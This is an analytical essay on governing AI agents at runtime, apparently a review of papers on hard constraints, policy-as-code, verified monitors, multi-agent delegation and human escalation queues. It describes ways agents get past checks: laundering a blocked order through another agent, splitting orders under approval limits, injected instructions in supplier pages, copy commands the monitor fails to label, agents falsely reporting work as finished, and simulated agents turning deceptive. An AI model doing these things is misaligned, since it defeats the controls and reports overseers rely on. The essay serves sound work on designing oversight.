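Suppose a risky action gains 100 and a violation carries a penalty of 1,000,000. An agent that maximizes expected reward takes the action whenever the chance of a violation is below 100/1,000,100, or about 1 in 10,000. If the chance is 1 in 20,000, the action is worth about 50 on average, so the agent takes it every time. Over 20,000 such decisions, the chance of at least one violation is about 63%. Raising the penalty to 100 million only lowers the threshold to about 1 in a million. Besanson adds that very large penalties make the reward signal numerically difficult to work with.

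Besanson calls the claim "intentionally narrow". It establishes only that penalties fail in some cases. Any fixed penalty fails if the probability of a violation is small enough, but a designer who knows the probabilities can choose the penalty accordingly. If every risky action had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation, the penalty of 1,000,000 would be enough.

The example also doesn't prove that a ban is the better choice. If 1,000,000 accurately measures the harm, a 1 in 20,000 risk of it is worth taking for a gain of 100, because the expected loss is only 50. The argument matters most for rules that can't be traded against a gain, such as a legal ban on paying a sanctioned supplier. In Besanson's example, the violation happens by chance after the agent has acted, so a ban can exclude it only by forbidding the risky action altogether. A company that banned every action with any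 chance of going wrong could hardly buy anything. Hard constraints work best for facts that a checker can look up before the agent acts.

### From written policy to code

All these results assume a precise rule, but companies usually start from a document. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a way to translate such documents into Cedar, the policy language that Amazon's gateway also uses.

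A program first derives a list of valid actions and data types from the descriptions of the agent's tools. A language model then drafts the rules, and ordinary code checks the draft for faulty syntax, names that don't exist, contradictions and rules that can never apply. A second language model judges whether the draft means the same as the original document. The first model tries again if there are objections. The code checks are reliable, but they would pass a well-formed rule with the wrong threshold. Only the second model could catch that error, and it can make mistakes.

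Mondl and colleagues tested rule translation on the 88-rule medical policy from the study by Hong and colleagues, who had coded 23 of the rules by hand. In replays of recorded runs, the translated rules blocked many runs that the hand-coded rules had let through. On non-adversarial tasks, the translated rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record with the hand-coded rules in place.

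That is wide coverage, but it is hard to see how an agent could do much clinical work under it. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. Agents may have been blocked because they skipped these steps or because the code couldn't recognise them. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the code enforces, not how much work agents could still finish, so the figures don't show why the agents were blocked.

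Cedar also evaluates each request separately and keeps no history. To enforce the refund rule, another component has to record whether the customer has passed verification and include that fact in the request.

### Proving that a policy function is correct

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, go a step further and prove that the code of a rule meets its specification. A language model writes a policy function in Python, and also writes the conditions that the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the likeliest reading if there is no user to ask. It then runs tests, and finally passes the function to Nagini, a program that tries to prove a statement of the form

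{precondition} function {postcondition}.

A proof of the function shows that if the precondition is true when the function starts, the postcondition will be true when it ends. For the purchasing company, the postcondition might be that the function returns "allow" only if the supplier is approved. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the code.

The proof covers only the function, not the steps before and after it. Beforehand, a model turns the user's wishes into conditions, which Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge the user has to check by hand. Afterward, while the agent is working, another model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's data. If that model parses "60.000 euros", written in the continental style, as sixty, the function will let the order through without the manager's approval, even though its proof is correct.

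VeriGuard's results show the same gap. On a test of access rules for web agents, the verified functions were 95.1% to 97.2% accurate, and between 5% and 9% of the actions they blocked were permitted. On a separate set of attacks, VeriGuard and a plain language model acting as the guard both reduced the success rate to zero, but agents finished more of their legitimate work under VeriGuard, 63.3% of tasks against 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. VeriGuard's earlier stages had already reduced successful attacks to zero before the formal proof was added, so this benchmark cannot show what the proof contributes.

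VeriGuard stopped more attacks when its checks were binding. 11.9% of attacks succeeded when it only notified the agent of a violation and prompted it to plan again, and none succeeded when it also blocked the offending tool call.

### Proving that a whole policy keeps its promises

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) prove results about complete policies for agents that type commands into a computer. The main difficulty is that a command's wording may not reveal its effects. In their example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then runs the same upload command again. A checker should allow the first upload and block the second.

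Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the requests it makes to the operating system, and holds outgoing network traffic. It translates what it observed into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both. This recovers part of an edit automaton's power, because Tether can still undo changes in a disposable copy. Labels such as "sensitive" follow the data from file to file, which is why Tether blocks the second upload.

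In their experiments, Sistla and colleagues used a policy with 24 rules and many exceptions, too many for a reader to be sure of their combined effect. They therefore wrote down seven invariants, statements that must remain true throughout a run. One is that if the agent's context starts with no secret data, none ever enters it. Another is that no data reaches a blocked host. They proved all seven in Lean for action sequences of any length.

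The proofs can cover action sequences of any length because they work by induction. They only need to show that the invariant holds at the start and that no single allowed action can break it. A language model helped write the proofs, but this doesn't weaken them because Lean checks every step.

However, the theorems concern abstract actions, and the translation from real commands into those actions has not been proven correct. If the translation misses one way of copying a file, the copy won't carry the label and the monitor will allow the upload, even though every theorem still holds. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with large numbers of generated commands and with an agent told to get past the monitor, and they repaired the gaps they found. These tests are good engineering evidence, but they are not a proof and could have missed something.

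In replayed runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could model, along with 4.7% of harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, a model-based checker, caught 89.2% of the same attacks when given the same rules, and blocked 3.5% of harmless runs. Tether's perfect score depends on the selection of attacks. According to the Tether paper, 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other can be judged only by understanding the content, for example when an agent puts malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit, and no formal monitor can handle those runs. The policy was also refined using runs from the benchmarks, so it would probably raise more false alarms in a new workplace.

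### Where "no request bypasses the checker" comes from

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* proves by contradiction that no request bypasses its controls. The proof relies on the system's design, in which the robot accepts commands only from the control layer, so a request that bypassed the controls would also have to pass through that layer.

The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion does little more than restate the assumption. The difficulty is building a robot or a purchasing system that really has only one channel. Weng and colleagues found incomplete checks in most of their agent systems, which suggests that this assumption often fails.

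*Harnessing Embodied Agents* supports the proof with 240,000 logged decisions from its simulation, none of which shows a command arriving unchecked. But a command that bypassed the control layer would not appear in the logs. A check can also fail to stop an unauthorised action. In the same simulation, the controls intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions.

Sistla and colleagues also use "non-bypassability" for a narrower property, which they prove. If a policy includes another policy as a requirement, no additional rule or permission can override a refusal by the required one. This protects a company from a careless exception in its rule files. Whether a command can avoid the monitor altogether depends instead on the operating system, the tracing software and the network proxy.

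### A perfect checker of the wrong rule

Even with a single channel and a correct proof, the rule may not capture what the company wants. Schneider saw this problem in a very simple automaton that forbids sending messages after reading a file. It works only if "send" includes every way of getting a message out, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system.

The refund rule has the same weakness. If "refund" means a call to the refund tool, an agent that can also issue store credit can give the money away without triggering the rule.

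Formal methods can narrow this gap. Schneider recommends deriving a rule's consequences and trying the rule on scenarios to see whether the results match what people meant. The seven invariants in Tether serve a similar purpose, since a manager can judge "no data ever reaches a blocked host" more easily than 24 rules with exceptions. The proof fails if the rules and the invariants disagree, and someone then has to find out why, but it still succeeds if both leave out the same thing.

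The 50,000-euro threshold also has a gap, because it applies only to single orders. An agent can buy 60,000 euros' worth of chairs in two orders of 30,000 without the manager knowing. Ray's gate can keep a running total for each supplier, which would catch this. The total would have to include all agents' orders, because otherwise two agents could place one order each.

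## How rules combine and conflicts are settled among several agents

Split orders are one problem that can arise when several agents share a job. Other rules can also fail when agents pass work to one another, because each agent's checks cover only its own part of the job. Besanson extends SARC to multi-agent systems and describes what can go wrong when agents delegate. This extension is only a design, and SARC's simulation didn't test any of the multi-agent rules because it had only one purchasing agent.

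### What can go wrong when agents delegate

An agent's authority can grow when another agent delegates a task to it. Suppose the sourcing agent may spend 80,000 euros and the payment agent 40,000, and the sourcing agent asks the payment agent to order desks for 60,000. If the payment agent acts with the sourcing agent's authority, its limit doubles. The problem is worse if the ordering tool checks only the payment agent's login. If that login permits orders of up to 500,000 euros, the tool will accept any order up to that amount, regardless of either agent's limit.

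A rule can also get lost when one agent hands a task to another. If the sourcing agent may not use unapproved suppliers but the payment agent has no such rule, the sourcing agent can get a forbidden order placed by passing it on. Besanson calls this constraint laundering. An agent may do this without scheming, if it looks for another way after being blocked and finds this one.

Sometimes the receiving agent has the rule but not the facts. A rule against exceeding a department's annual budget is useless to a payment agent that has no access to the budget. In SARC, an agent therefore inherits its caller's rules, and the system tests each rule at the deepest level of the chain where the necessary information is available. For a rule declared at level *i* and an action taken at level *j*, that level is

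*j′* = max{*k* : *i* ≤ *k* ≤ *j*, and the rule can be decided at level *k*}.

The system prefers to test a rule at the deepest level that can read the data the rule needs, because the information there is the most recent. For example, if the orchestrator is level 0, the sourcing agent level 1 and the payment agent level 2, and only the first two can read the budget, the system tests the budget rule at level 1.

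However, an early test may lack the information it needs. Before handing over a job, the orchestrator in Besanson's pseudocode tests any hard rule that the worker cannot test. The worker hasn't proposed a call at that point, so if the job is "buy 40 desks", there is no supplier or price to test. For such rules, a company would do better to give the payment agent's gate the missing data or to put the check in the ordering tool.

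The text agents pass to each other may also contain instructions from outsiders. The sourcing agent might read a supplier's web page with a hidden request to pay into a new account, and repeat the request in its summary for the payment agent. Besanson would tag outside information with its source, and block or escalate any high-stakes action that relies on an untrusted source. The tag has to carry over to the summary, so the safe course is to treat the whole summary as untrusted.

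### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Agents can each follow their own rules and still produce a forbidden result. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a bank with an information barrier between its advisory and trading sides. The advisory agent opens the restricted file on a pending deal, then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each action is allowed on its own. But the trading agent's answer can contain information related to the deal, which the advisory agent then holds together with the restricted file. Checking either agent alone would not reveal the violation.

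They therefore define a policy over everything that has happened so far:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1].

Here *A* is the agent, *P* is the path of steps it has completed, *s*\* is the step it proposes next, and Σ is a record that all the agents share. The result is the probability that *s*\* would violate the policy. In the bank, the system enters the barrier's tag in Σ when the advisory agent opens the deal file. When that agent proposes to involve the trading side, the policy finds the tag and returns 1. Ordinary access control uses only *A* and the type of action, so it would permit both steps. The policy works much like Schneider's automaton, except that its memory covers several agents.

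Most useful policies return only 0 or 1, but some return values in between. One policy for outgoing messages divides the highest sensitivity level of any data read so far by the highest level on the scale. If an agent has read a level 3 file on a four-level scale and then tries to email someone outside, the policy returns 0.75.

Kaptein and colleagues combine the policies into one score, the probability that the step violates at least one of them:

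*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

If any policy returns 1, the score is 1, so one policy is enough to stop an action. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a score of about 0.40, which might stop an action that none of them would have stopped alone. The formula treats the policies as independent, although several of them may depend on the same fact. Kaptein and colleagues list this interaction among their open problems, along with the lack of data for turning the scores into real probabilities. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

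They also leave open how much a sub-agent should report back to the agent that called it. At a minimum, they want the caller's record to include the most sensitive level of data the sub-agent touched and any barrier tags it triggered. Otherwise, an agent could have another agent read a secret file without its own record showing it.

A shared record must also be up to date. Suppose two agents each propose a 30,000-euro order to the same supplier at the same time. Each check reads a total of zero and allows its order, even if the two orders together exceed the limit. Kaptein and colleagues describe an implementation that lets the shared record lag slightly, and they acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once.

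A lock can prevent one program from sending data during another's exclusive reservation. Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026), in *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control*, tested one in an emulated mobile network, where scripted programs sent commands to shared radio equipment. Such violations occurred in 66 of 72 four-minute test windows without the lock and in none with it. But the completion rate of other requests fell by about 8 percentage points, partly because the lock could not distinguish a reservation's owner from other programs and refused the owner's requests too.

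### How SARC combines rules and authority

Besanson gives these rules for combining the constraints of several agents:

- Hard constraints add up, so an action proceeds only if no agent's hard constraint blocks it.
- When soft constraints overlap, the system charges the highest cost instead of the sum, because two agents may be applying the same regulation.
- An action runs under the authority that everyone in its call chain has in common.
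- If an action needs authority from several people, all of them must give it, unless the designers have declared that one is enough.
- A conflict that no declared rule settles goes to a person.

Because hard constraints add up, each new agent can make the system stricter but never more lenient, and eventually the system may have no permitted action left. For example, if one agent may buy only from suppliers with an environmental certificate, another may pay only suppliers with a euro account, and no supplier has both, the purchase cannot go ahead. SARC sends such cases to a person, who cannot waive either rule but can cancel the purchase or ask the people who maintain the rules to change one.

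For authority, let *p*₀ be the person who started the job and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ the agents through which it has passed. The authority at depth *k* is

auth*ₖ* = authority(*p*₀) ∩ authority(*p*₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(*pₖ*).

Adding another set to an intersection can never enlarge it, so delegation never adds authority. In the desk example, suppose the department head may spend 100,000 euros, the sourcing agent 80,000 and the payment agent 40,000. The limit for an order is then 40,000 euros, the most that all three are authorized to spend.

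| What the sourcing agent passes to the payment agent | Within the common authority? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One order for 30,000 euros | Yes | Goes on to the other checks |
| One order for 60,000 euros | No | Refused, although the sourcing agent's own limit would cover it |
| Two orders for 30,000 euros each | Yes, each of them | Both go on, unless another rule limits the total |

The limit would also be 40,000 euros if the two agents' limits were swapped. The manager's approval rule starts at 50,000 euros, but no order that large can get through on this route, so the approval would be pointless. If the company wants managers to be able to approve desks for 60,000 euros, it has to raise the payment agent's limit first.

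The result also depends on which agent calls which. If the orchestrator calls the sourcing agent and then calls the payment agent itself, the sourcing agent's limit doesn't apply to the payment agent because the sourcing agent isn't in its call chain. If the requesting agent has no spending authority and calls the others directly, the intersection is empty and SARC aborts the run. Designers therefore have to decide whether a limit covers what an agent may spend or what it may ask others to spend.

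The tool also has to enforce the intersection. Besanson requires tools to act on the authority that comes with the call, not on whatever the last agent's login permits. A tool that checks only logins can't do this, so a gateway in front of it would have to enforce the intersection.

The default that everyone must agree matters when several people share authority over a decision. A purchase might need a request from the department, approval from the manager and money from finance. If any one of them were enough by default, the department could approve its own purchases. Letting any one person decide makes sense in some settings, such as a hospital where any senior clinician may authorise an emergency exception, but the designers have to declare that rule.

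### A ranking fixed in advance

These rules settle many conflicts automatically, because a block always overrides a permission. Other conflicts require a decision about which rule or agent should prevail. Ranking the rules before the system starts is the easiest way to make that decision.

For escalations, Besanson ranks legal rules above contractual ones and contractual rules above operational ones. A 60,000-euro order to a new supplier might trigger both a legal approval rule and a company rule that new suppliers need a review. The legal rule then takes precedence. If two rules have the same rank, a fixed order of sources breaks the tie, though the result may not be sensible.

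A ranking of rules resolves a given conflict the same way every time, and an auditor can check it quickly. However, it covers only the conflicts someone foresaw. Thirty rules form 435 pairs, and few companies will think through all of them.

### A vote with a veto

Liu and colleagues let several verifiers vote on conflicts that arise while a system is running. In one of their examples, an agent tries to put a radio cell to sleep to save energy while another agent is changing the same resources to protect the service that customers have paid for. One verifier checks the network load and another checks the service guarantees. If all the verifiers approve, the cell may go to sleep. If any verifier vetoes, the system rejects the request. In every other case, such as one approval and one "unsure", or no votes at all, the request goes to a person.

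Adding verifiers quickly makes this rule stricter. In the simulation, each verifier vetoed with probability 0.05 + 0.3*r* + 0.2λ, where *r* is the request's risk score and λ is the network load. If it didn't veto, it was unsure 5% of the time and otherwise approved. With *r* = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, each verifier has a 24% chance of vetoing. If the votes are independent, two verifiers both approve about 52% of such requests, and all four approve only about 27% when there are four.

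The simulation sent about 5% of decisions to a person but did not model how long the person would take or what they would decide. A simpler design had no voting and refused any action when the load was too high. It saved more energy, had the same rate of unsafe actions, and sent no decisions to people. Because the votes were random draws, this is not strong evidence against voting, and the simulation cannot show whether real verifiers would veto the right requests. Verifiers that run on the same model and read the same data would probably make some of the same mistakes, and Ray's results on combining judges suggest that adding more of them would help little.

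Liu and colleagues tested two additions more directly. The first blocks actions whose approval is out of date. For example, agents may vote to approve a 30,000-euro order because 35,000 euros remain in the budget, but another agent may spend 10,000 before the order goes out. The system compares version numbers immediately before releasing an action and rejects the action if anything relevant has changed. In the emulated network, it rejected all 13 valid test attempts to act on an outdated approval.

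The other addition limits how often an agent can resubmit a rejected request. SARC's pseudocode sets no such limit. By default, the system evaluates a request at most four times, and each new version must show progress, for example by repairing a missing field. After two attempts in a row without progress, the system sends the case to a person. When Liu and colleagues simulated this with scripted agents, every request ended within the limit, including those that could never succeed. Without these limits, agents that read the reasons for rejection and tried to repair their requests were still retrying half of the impossible ones when the experiment cut them off at 24 attempts.

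### A fixed route through other agents

A system can also pass uncertain cases to other agents before escalating them to a person. *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows* (Joshi and Rudow, 2026) does this with a process map that has no loops, so every case must come to an end. A first agent labels each case as safe, unsafe or uncertain. If the first agent cannot settle a case, a triage agent sends it to an agent for business risk or one for legal questions. Cases that those agents cannot settle go to a person. The system can ask each agent the same question several times and take the majority answer, using disagreement among the answers to measure how unsure the agent is.

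They tested this on 112 chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm, using GPT-5 with instructions written for a hospital, and compared it with a single agent. The figures below are averages over five runs.

| | Single agent | Map, one answer per agent | Map, five answers per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to a person | 17.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Unsafe replies passed as safe | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
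| Safe replies marked as unsafe | 14.8 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 88.0% | 84.3% |

The map nearly eliminated human review, but it may also have let through more unsafe replies. The set had only 44 unsafe replies, which is too few to tell, since the differences are within the margin of error. Letting unsafe replies through is the most serious error in a hospital, so the time saved on review is not yet a good reason to adopt the map there.

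The accuracy figures also make it look better than it is. They appear to count every case sent to a person as a mistake, which lowers the single agent's score whenever it asks. Among the cases that the agents decided themselves, accuracy rose from roughly 82% to 88% with one answer per agent, a real but much smaller gain. This is also a single case study in which the agents only labelled text. Agents that divide up a purchase would have to settle disagreements about actions, where a mistake costs money before anyone can correct it.

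### A verifier that alone can accept work as finished

Agents can disagree about whether a job is done. The payment agent may report that it has bought the desks when it has only sent an enquiry. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which only a separate verifier can accept an agent's claim to have finished. The verifier checks eleven conditions, including sufficient evidence, a clear owner, up-to-date information and the absence of a veto, and the job stays open if any of them fails.

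The verifier can read the work but not change it. If it could repair a faulty order before approving it, it would be approving its own repair, and the log would no longer show whether the original work was good.

Nguyen and Tran examined 1,801 verification events from one system. Of the 1,800 with a known outcome, 99.5% were successes, but this is little evidence of how the system performs in real work, because one reporting cluster produced 1,762 of the events and only 17 came from production. The verifier blocked 8 of those 17, which could mean that it caught many premature claims or that it was much too strict. No outside reviewer judged which. Nguyen and Tran also did not compare the system with one that lacked the verifier. They claim only that the verifier leaves a record of why the system accepted or withheld each claim, not that it improves results.

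A second, advisory checker flagged 518 stored cases as risky, but only 2 of those warnings were correct. It had no power to block anything, which was sensible because an agent that had to answer 516 false alarms would get very little done.

### Undoing completed steps

Some conflicts appear only after part of the work is finished. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) handles these with sagas, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987. A saga pairs each step *T*ᵢ with a compensating step *C*ᵢ that reverses its effect. If *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order, from *C*ⱼ₋₁ back to *C*₁.

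To buy desks, a system might reserve the budget, order the desks and book the installers. If no installer is available, the system cancels the order and then releases the budget. To do this, it needs a record of what each step did and which other steps depend on that step, since the agent that placed the order may no longer have the details in its context.

Compensation doesn't exactly restore the earlier state. The supplier may charge a cancellation fee, and nobody can withdraw an email that the supplier has read. Other agents may also have acted in the meantime, for instance by selling the old desks. A compensating step is a state-changing action, so it should go through the checker like any other. If the checker blocks a cancellation, it could leave a purchase half undone, and designers should test for that in advance.

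In March 2025, Chang and Geng gave four models two scheduling problems, each with and without a disruption. In one, a family had to cook and collect relatives from the airport before a six o'clock dinner, and the disruption was a three-hour flight delay. Claude 3.7's new plan broke the instructions by leaving the oven unattended, halving the driving time from the airport and moving dinner to half past six. In the other, DeepSeek R1 responded to a traffic alert by sending a driver to the airport when he had already been there.

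These examples show why a system should keep completed steps and standing rules outside the model. But they are worked cases without success rates, and the models are long out of date. The agents made no real bookings, so the experiments didn't test whether compensation works when a hotel or supplier has to cooperate.

### Whether agents should settle disputes themselves

Agents could also talk a conflict through. Suppose the sourcing agent prefers a cheap supplier that delivers desks in three weeks, but the requesting agent needs them in two. They might agree to buy half the desks from a faster supplier. The agents already have the details, and a manager might have nothing to add. Fixed rankings can't cover every such case, and people may not be able to handle all the rest. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a fleet of agents produces more approval requests than people can properly review.

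Besanson forbids agents to negotiate conflicts between constraints, on the grounds that nobody can audit the result. Even if a company saves every word the agents exchange, an auditor has no rule to compare the outcome with. Kaptein and colleagues want policies to be deterministic for a similar reason. An auditor with the same inputs can then recompute the decision, whereas a second run of a negotiation might end differently. A transcript in which agents cite the rules is also weak evidence that they followed them, since many of the agents that Lee and colleagues studied wrote a rule down just before breaking it.

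*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes institutions for agents. One branch would set the rules for a job, another would carry it out, and a third would check the results and refer disputes to a judicial body. Every decision would be recorded in a log that nobody can alter. This separation would stop agents from judging their own work, but the same dispute could still get different rulings if the judge is a language model. The proposal hasn't been tested, and it comes from a foundation that is developing the blockchain and token on which the system would run. Ruan cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises, although they weren't rewarded for deception itself. Ruan treats this result as an argument for institutions, but it is also a reason not to trust bargains between agents.

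The audit objection is weaker than it seems, because a manager's judgement isn't repeatable either. A manager can at least answer for a decision and lose the job over a bad one. But if repeatability is the standard, the objection is a reason to prefer fixed rules to both agents and people.

The risk of letting agents settle a dispute themselves depends on its subject. If two agents disagree about delivery dates, the checker can test whatever they agree on like any other proposal, and the worst outcome is a poor purchase that the rules would have allowed anyway. But if they settle whether an emergency exception applies, they are deciding what the checker should enforce. That decision should go to a person, who can also add the answer to the ranking to prevent the same conflict from recurring.

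## When to stop for a person and what happens during the wait

An escalation takes up a reviewer's time and delays the job, so a company cannot send every action to a person. The system's designers have to choose which actions to stop and how long a stopped action may wait. The system must then carry out the person's decision, and recent tests show that some systems don't.

### Six kinds of trigger

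Designers use six main kinds of trigger, which a company can combine.

| Trigger | Example in the purchasing company | Where the checker finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Changing a supplier's bank account | The name of the tool |
| Amount | An order of 50,000 euros or more | A value in the tool call |
| Irreversibility | Made-to-measure desks that the supplier won't take back | A list of actions, or the contract terms |
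| Low confidence | The agent is unsure whether two records describe the same supplier | An estimate from the agent or another model |
| Conflict | Two rules or two verifiers disagree, and no ranking settles it | The results of the other checks |
| Repeated blocks | An agent has resubmitted a refused order twice without fixing it | A count in the system's records |

Besanson suggests escalation triggers based on the type of action for the high-risk uses that the EU AI Act lists. In employment, every decision to hire, promote or dismiss someone would go to a person. For access to essential services, only refusals would go to a person, presumably because a wrong refusal does the applicant more harm than a wrong approval. Guidance on agents from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible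 actions.

Combining triggers can keep the number of requests down. In the Business Times opinion piece *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB gives the example of a large transfer to a new counterparty. A bank that stops only transfers that are both large and to someone new will ask a person far less often than one that stops every large transfer. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20 to 25% for use of the model. The shares will differ for other kinds of work, but a company that adds triggers freely may end up paying mostly for reviewers.

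Low confidence is the least dependable trigger. A deterministic checker can read the amount directly from the call, but a confidence estimate comes from a model, and if the model is confidently wrong, its estimate won't trigger a request for human review. It is therefore safer to use confidence only to add requests, not to cancel those triggered by the amount.

### When asking is worth the cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, derive a simple rule for using confidence. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of being right, a wrong action costs *E*, and a review costs *R*, which is less than *E*. A correct action costs nothing. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*E*. If it asks, the cost is *R*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

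*R* < (1 − *p*)*E*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *R*/*E*.

If the loss from an error is four times the loss from a review, the agent should ask a person whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/4, or 75%. The threshold is 50% when the ratio is two, 90% when it is ten and 98% when it is fifty. If the agent estimates its chance of being right correctly, any other threshold gives a higher average loss, because the agent either asks when acting has a lower expected loss or acts when asking does.

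The same inequality also gives a reason for triggers based on amounts. It can be rearranged to show that the agents should ask when *E* > *R*/(1 − *p*). Suppose the agents choose badly in 1 of every 1,000 orders, a bad order wastes its full value, and a review costs the company 50 euros. A manager should then see every order above 50/0.001 = 50,000 euros. Few companies know these numbers well enough to calculate a threshold this way, but the formula shows how the threshold should change with them. For example, it should double if the agents' error rate halves.

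The rule also requires the agent to estimate its own chance of being right accurately. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider an agent that always estimates its chance as *p* + *b* when the true chance is *p*. It then requests a review only when *p* is below 1 − *R*/*E* − *b*. If the correct threshold is 75%, an agent that is overconfident by 10 percentage points acts alone whenever its true chance is above 65%. At 70%, its expected loss from acting is 0.3 × 4*R* = 1.2*R*, compared with *R* for a review. An agent that is underconfident by 10 points keeps requesting reviews up to 85%, even though its expected loss from acting at 80% is only 0.8*R*.

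They prove that the expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the extra loss is proportional to *b*², so doubling the bias quadruples it. In experiments, they found that models differ widely both in this bias and in the threshold they apply.

The derivation assumes that the reviewer is always right. In the model, the correct answer is by definition the one the human prefers, so an escalated case costs *R* and can never cost *E*. A real manager can approve a bad order. If the manager decides wrongly with probability *q*, asking costs *R* + *qE*, and the agent should ask only when

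*p* < 1 − *q* − *R*/*E*.

If an error costs four times as much as a review, a manager who is wrong 10% of the time lowers the threshold from 75% to 65%, and one who is wrong 40% of the time lowers it to 35%. The manager's error rate, *q*, has to be measured in experiments with reviewers, and it probably varies from case to case. An order that confuses the agent may also confuse the manager, so *q* may be highest where the agent most needs help.

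The model also treats the cost of a review as fixed, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list among its limitations. When several requests compete for the same reviewers, each one makes the others wait.

### How long requests wait

Besanson uses a standard queueing model to estimate the wait. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and there are *c* reviewers, each of whom can handle μ requests per hour. The average wait before a reviewer picks up a request is

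*W* = *P*/(*c*μ − λ),

where *P* is the probability that all the reviewers are busy when a request arrives. The denominator is the spare capacity, meaning the number of requests per hour that the reviewers could handle beyond those that arrive.

The Erlang C formula, which telephone engineers developed for call queues, gives *P*. Let *a* = λ/μ be the workload, measured in reviewers, and let ρ = *a*/*c* be the share of their time that the reviewers are busy. Then

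*P* = *B*/(1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)! + *B*), with *B* = *a*ᶜ/(*c*!(1 − ρ)).

Suppose the purchasing company has two reviewers who take three minutes per case on average, so each can handle 20 an hour. If 20 cases arrive per hour, *a* is 1 and ρ is 0.5, so *B* is 1 and *P* is 1/3. The average wait is (1/3)/(40 − 20) hours, or one minute.

If 36 cases arrive per hour, *a* is 1.8 and ρ is 0.9. *B* rises to 16.2 and *P* to 16.2/19, or about 0.85. The reviewers can handle only four more cases an hour, so the average wait is 0.85/4 hours, or about 12.8 minutes. The wait is almost 13 times as long, although the number of cases has less than doubled.

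The table adds two intermediate cases and the share of requests still undecided ten minutes after they arrive. The ten minutes include both the wait and the review.

| Reviewers | Cases per hour | Time reviewers are busy | Average wait | No decision after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 1.0 minute | 8% |
| 2 | 30 | 75% | 3.9 minutes | 23% |
| 2 | 36 | 90% | 12.8 minutes | 54% |
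| 3 | 36 | 60% | 0.9 minutes | 7% |

Besanson compares the average wait with the action's reversibility window, the period in which the action can be stopped or undone without the cost growing. If the window is ten minutes, an average wait of 12.8 minutes is too long, but an average below ten minutes isn't enough either. At 30 cases an hour, the average wait is under four minutes, yet almost a quarter of the requests wait more than ten. A company should therefore set a target for the share of requests answered within the window.

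The model underestimates waits when agents send requests in bursts, because it assumes that requests arrive independently. If an orchestrator starts 20 large orders at nine o'clock and nothing else happens for an hour, the hourly rate is only 20, but the last order waits about 27 minutes. The model also assumes that a few reviews take very long, which biases its estimates upward. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average wait would be roughly half as long. Reviewers may also hurry when they notice a long queue, which shortens the wait but may make the reviews worse.

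The queue also changes the cost threshold. At 20 cases an hour, one more case per hour adds about four minutes of waiting, summed over all the cases. At 36, it adds about three hours and twenty minutes. The same three-minute review therefore causes far more delay when the reviewers are busy, so a doubtful order that is worth sending to a manager on a quiet morning may not be worth sending at the end of the financial year.

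### What to do when the wait is too long

Adding a reviewer shortens the wait a great deal when the existing ones are nearly always busy. In the example, a third reviewer cuts the average wait from 12.8 minutes to 53 seconds. Each reviewer is then idle 40% of the time, which makes the quick answers possible, though a manager may see it as waste.

The company can also request human review less often. Cutting requests from 36 to 30 an hour, for instance by raising the threshold for orders from familiar suppliers, brings the average wait below four minutes. The requests to drop are those where an error would cost little more than the review.

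Another way to reduce requests is to tell the agents the rules, so that they propose fewer orders that will be sent back. Besanson argues that in a saturated queue, a planner that halves requests this way can help more than extra staff. In the example, halving the requests cuts the average wait to 46 seconds, slightly less than with a third reviewer. But instructions alone seem unlikely to halve the load, because an order for 60,000 euros needs approval however well the agent knows the threshold.

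Some escalation constraints would work better as hard constraints. If managers refuse nearly every order for a certain kind of product, blocking those orders automatically avoids the wait, though it also blocks the rare order that makes sense.

Besanson also lists escalating earlier as a remedy. The sourcing agent could ask for approval as soon as it has a price, while the requesting agent is still collecting delivery details. This gives the manager more time but doesn't shorten the queue, and it creates extra work if the order changes afterwards.

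SARC requires default-deny for the remaining cases, so at 36 cases an hour, many sensible orders would fail because nobody answered in time. Each denial removes a case from the queue and shortens the wait for the others, but the department still needs its desks and will probably ask again. A high rate of timeouts is a sign that the company doesn't have enough staff to apply its own rule.

### Ten minutes or seven days

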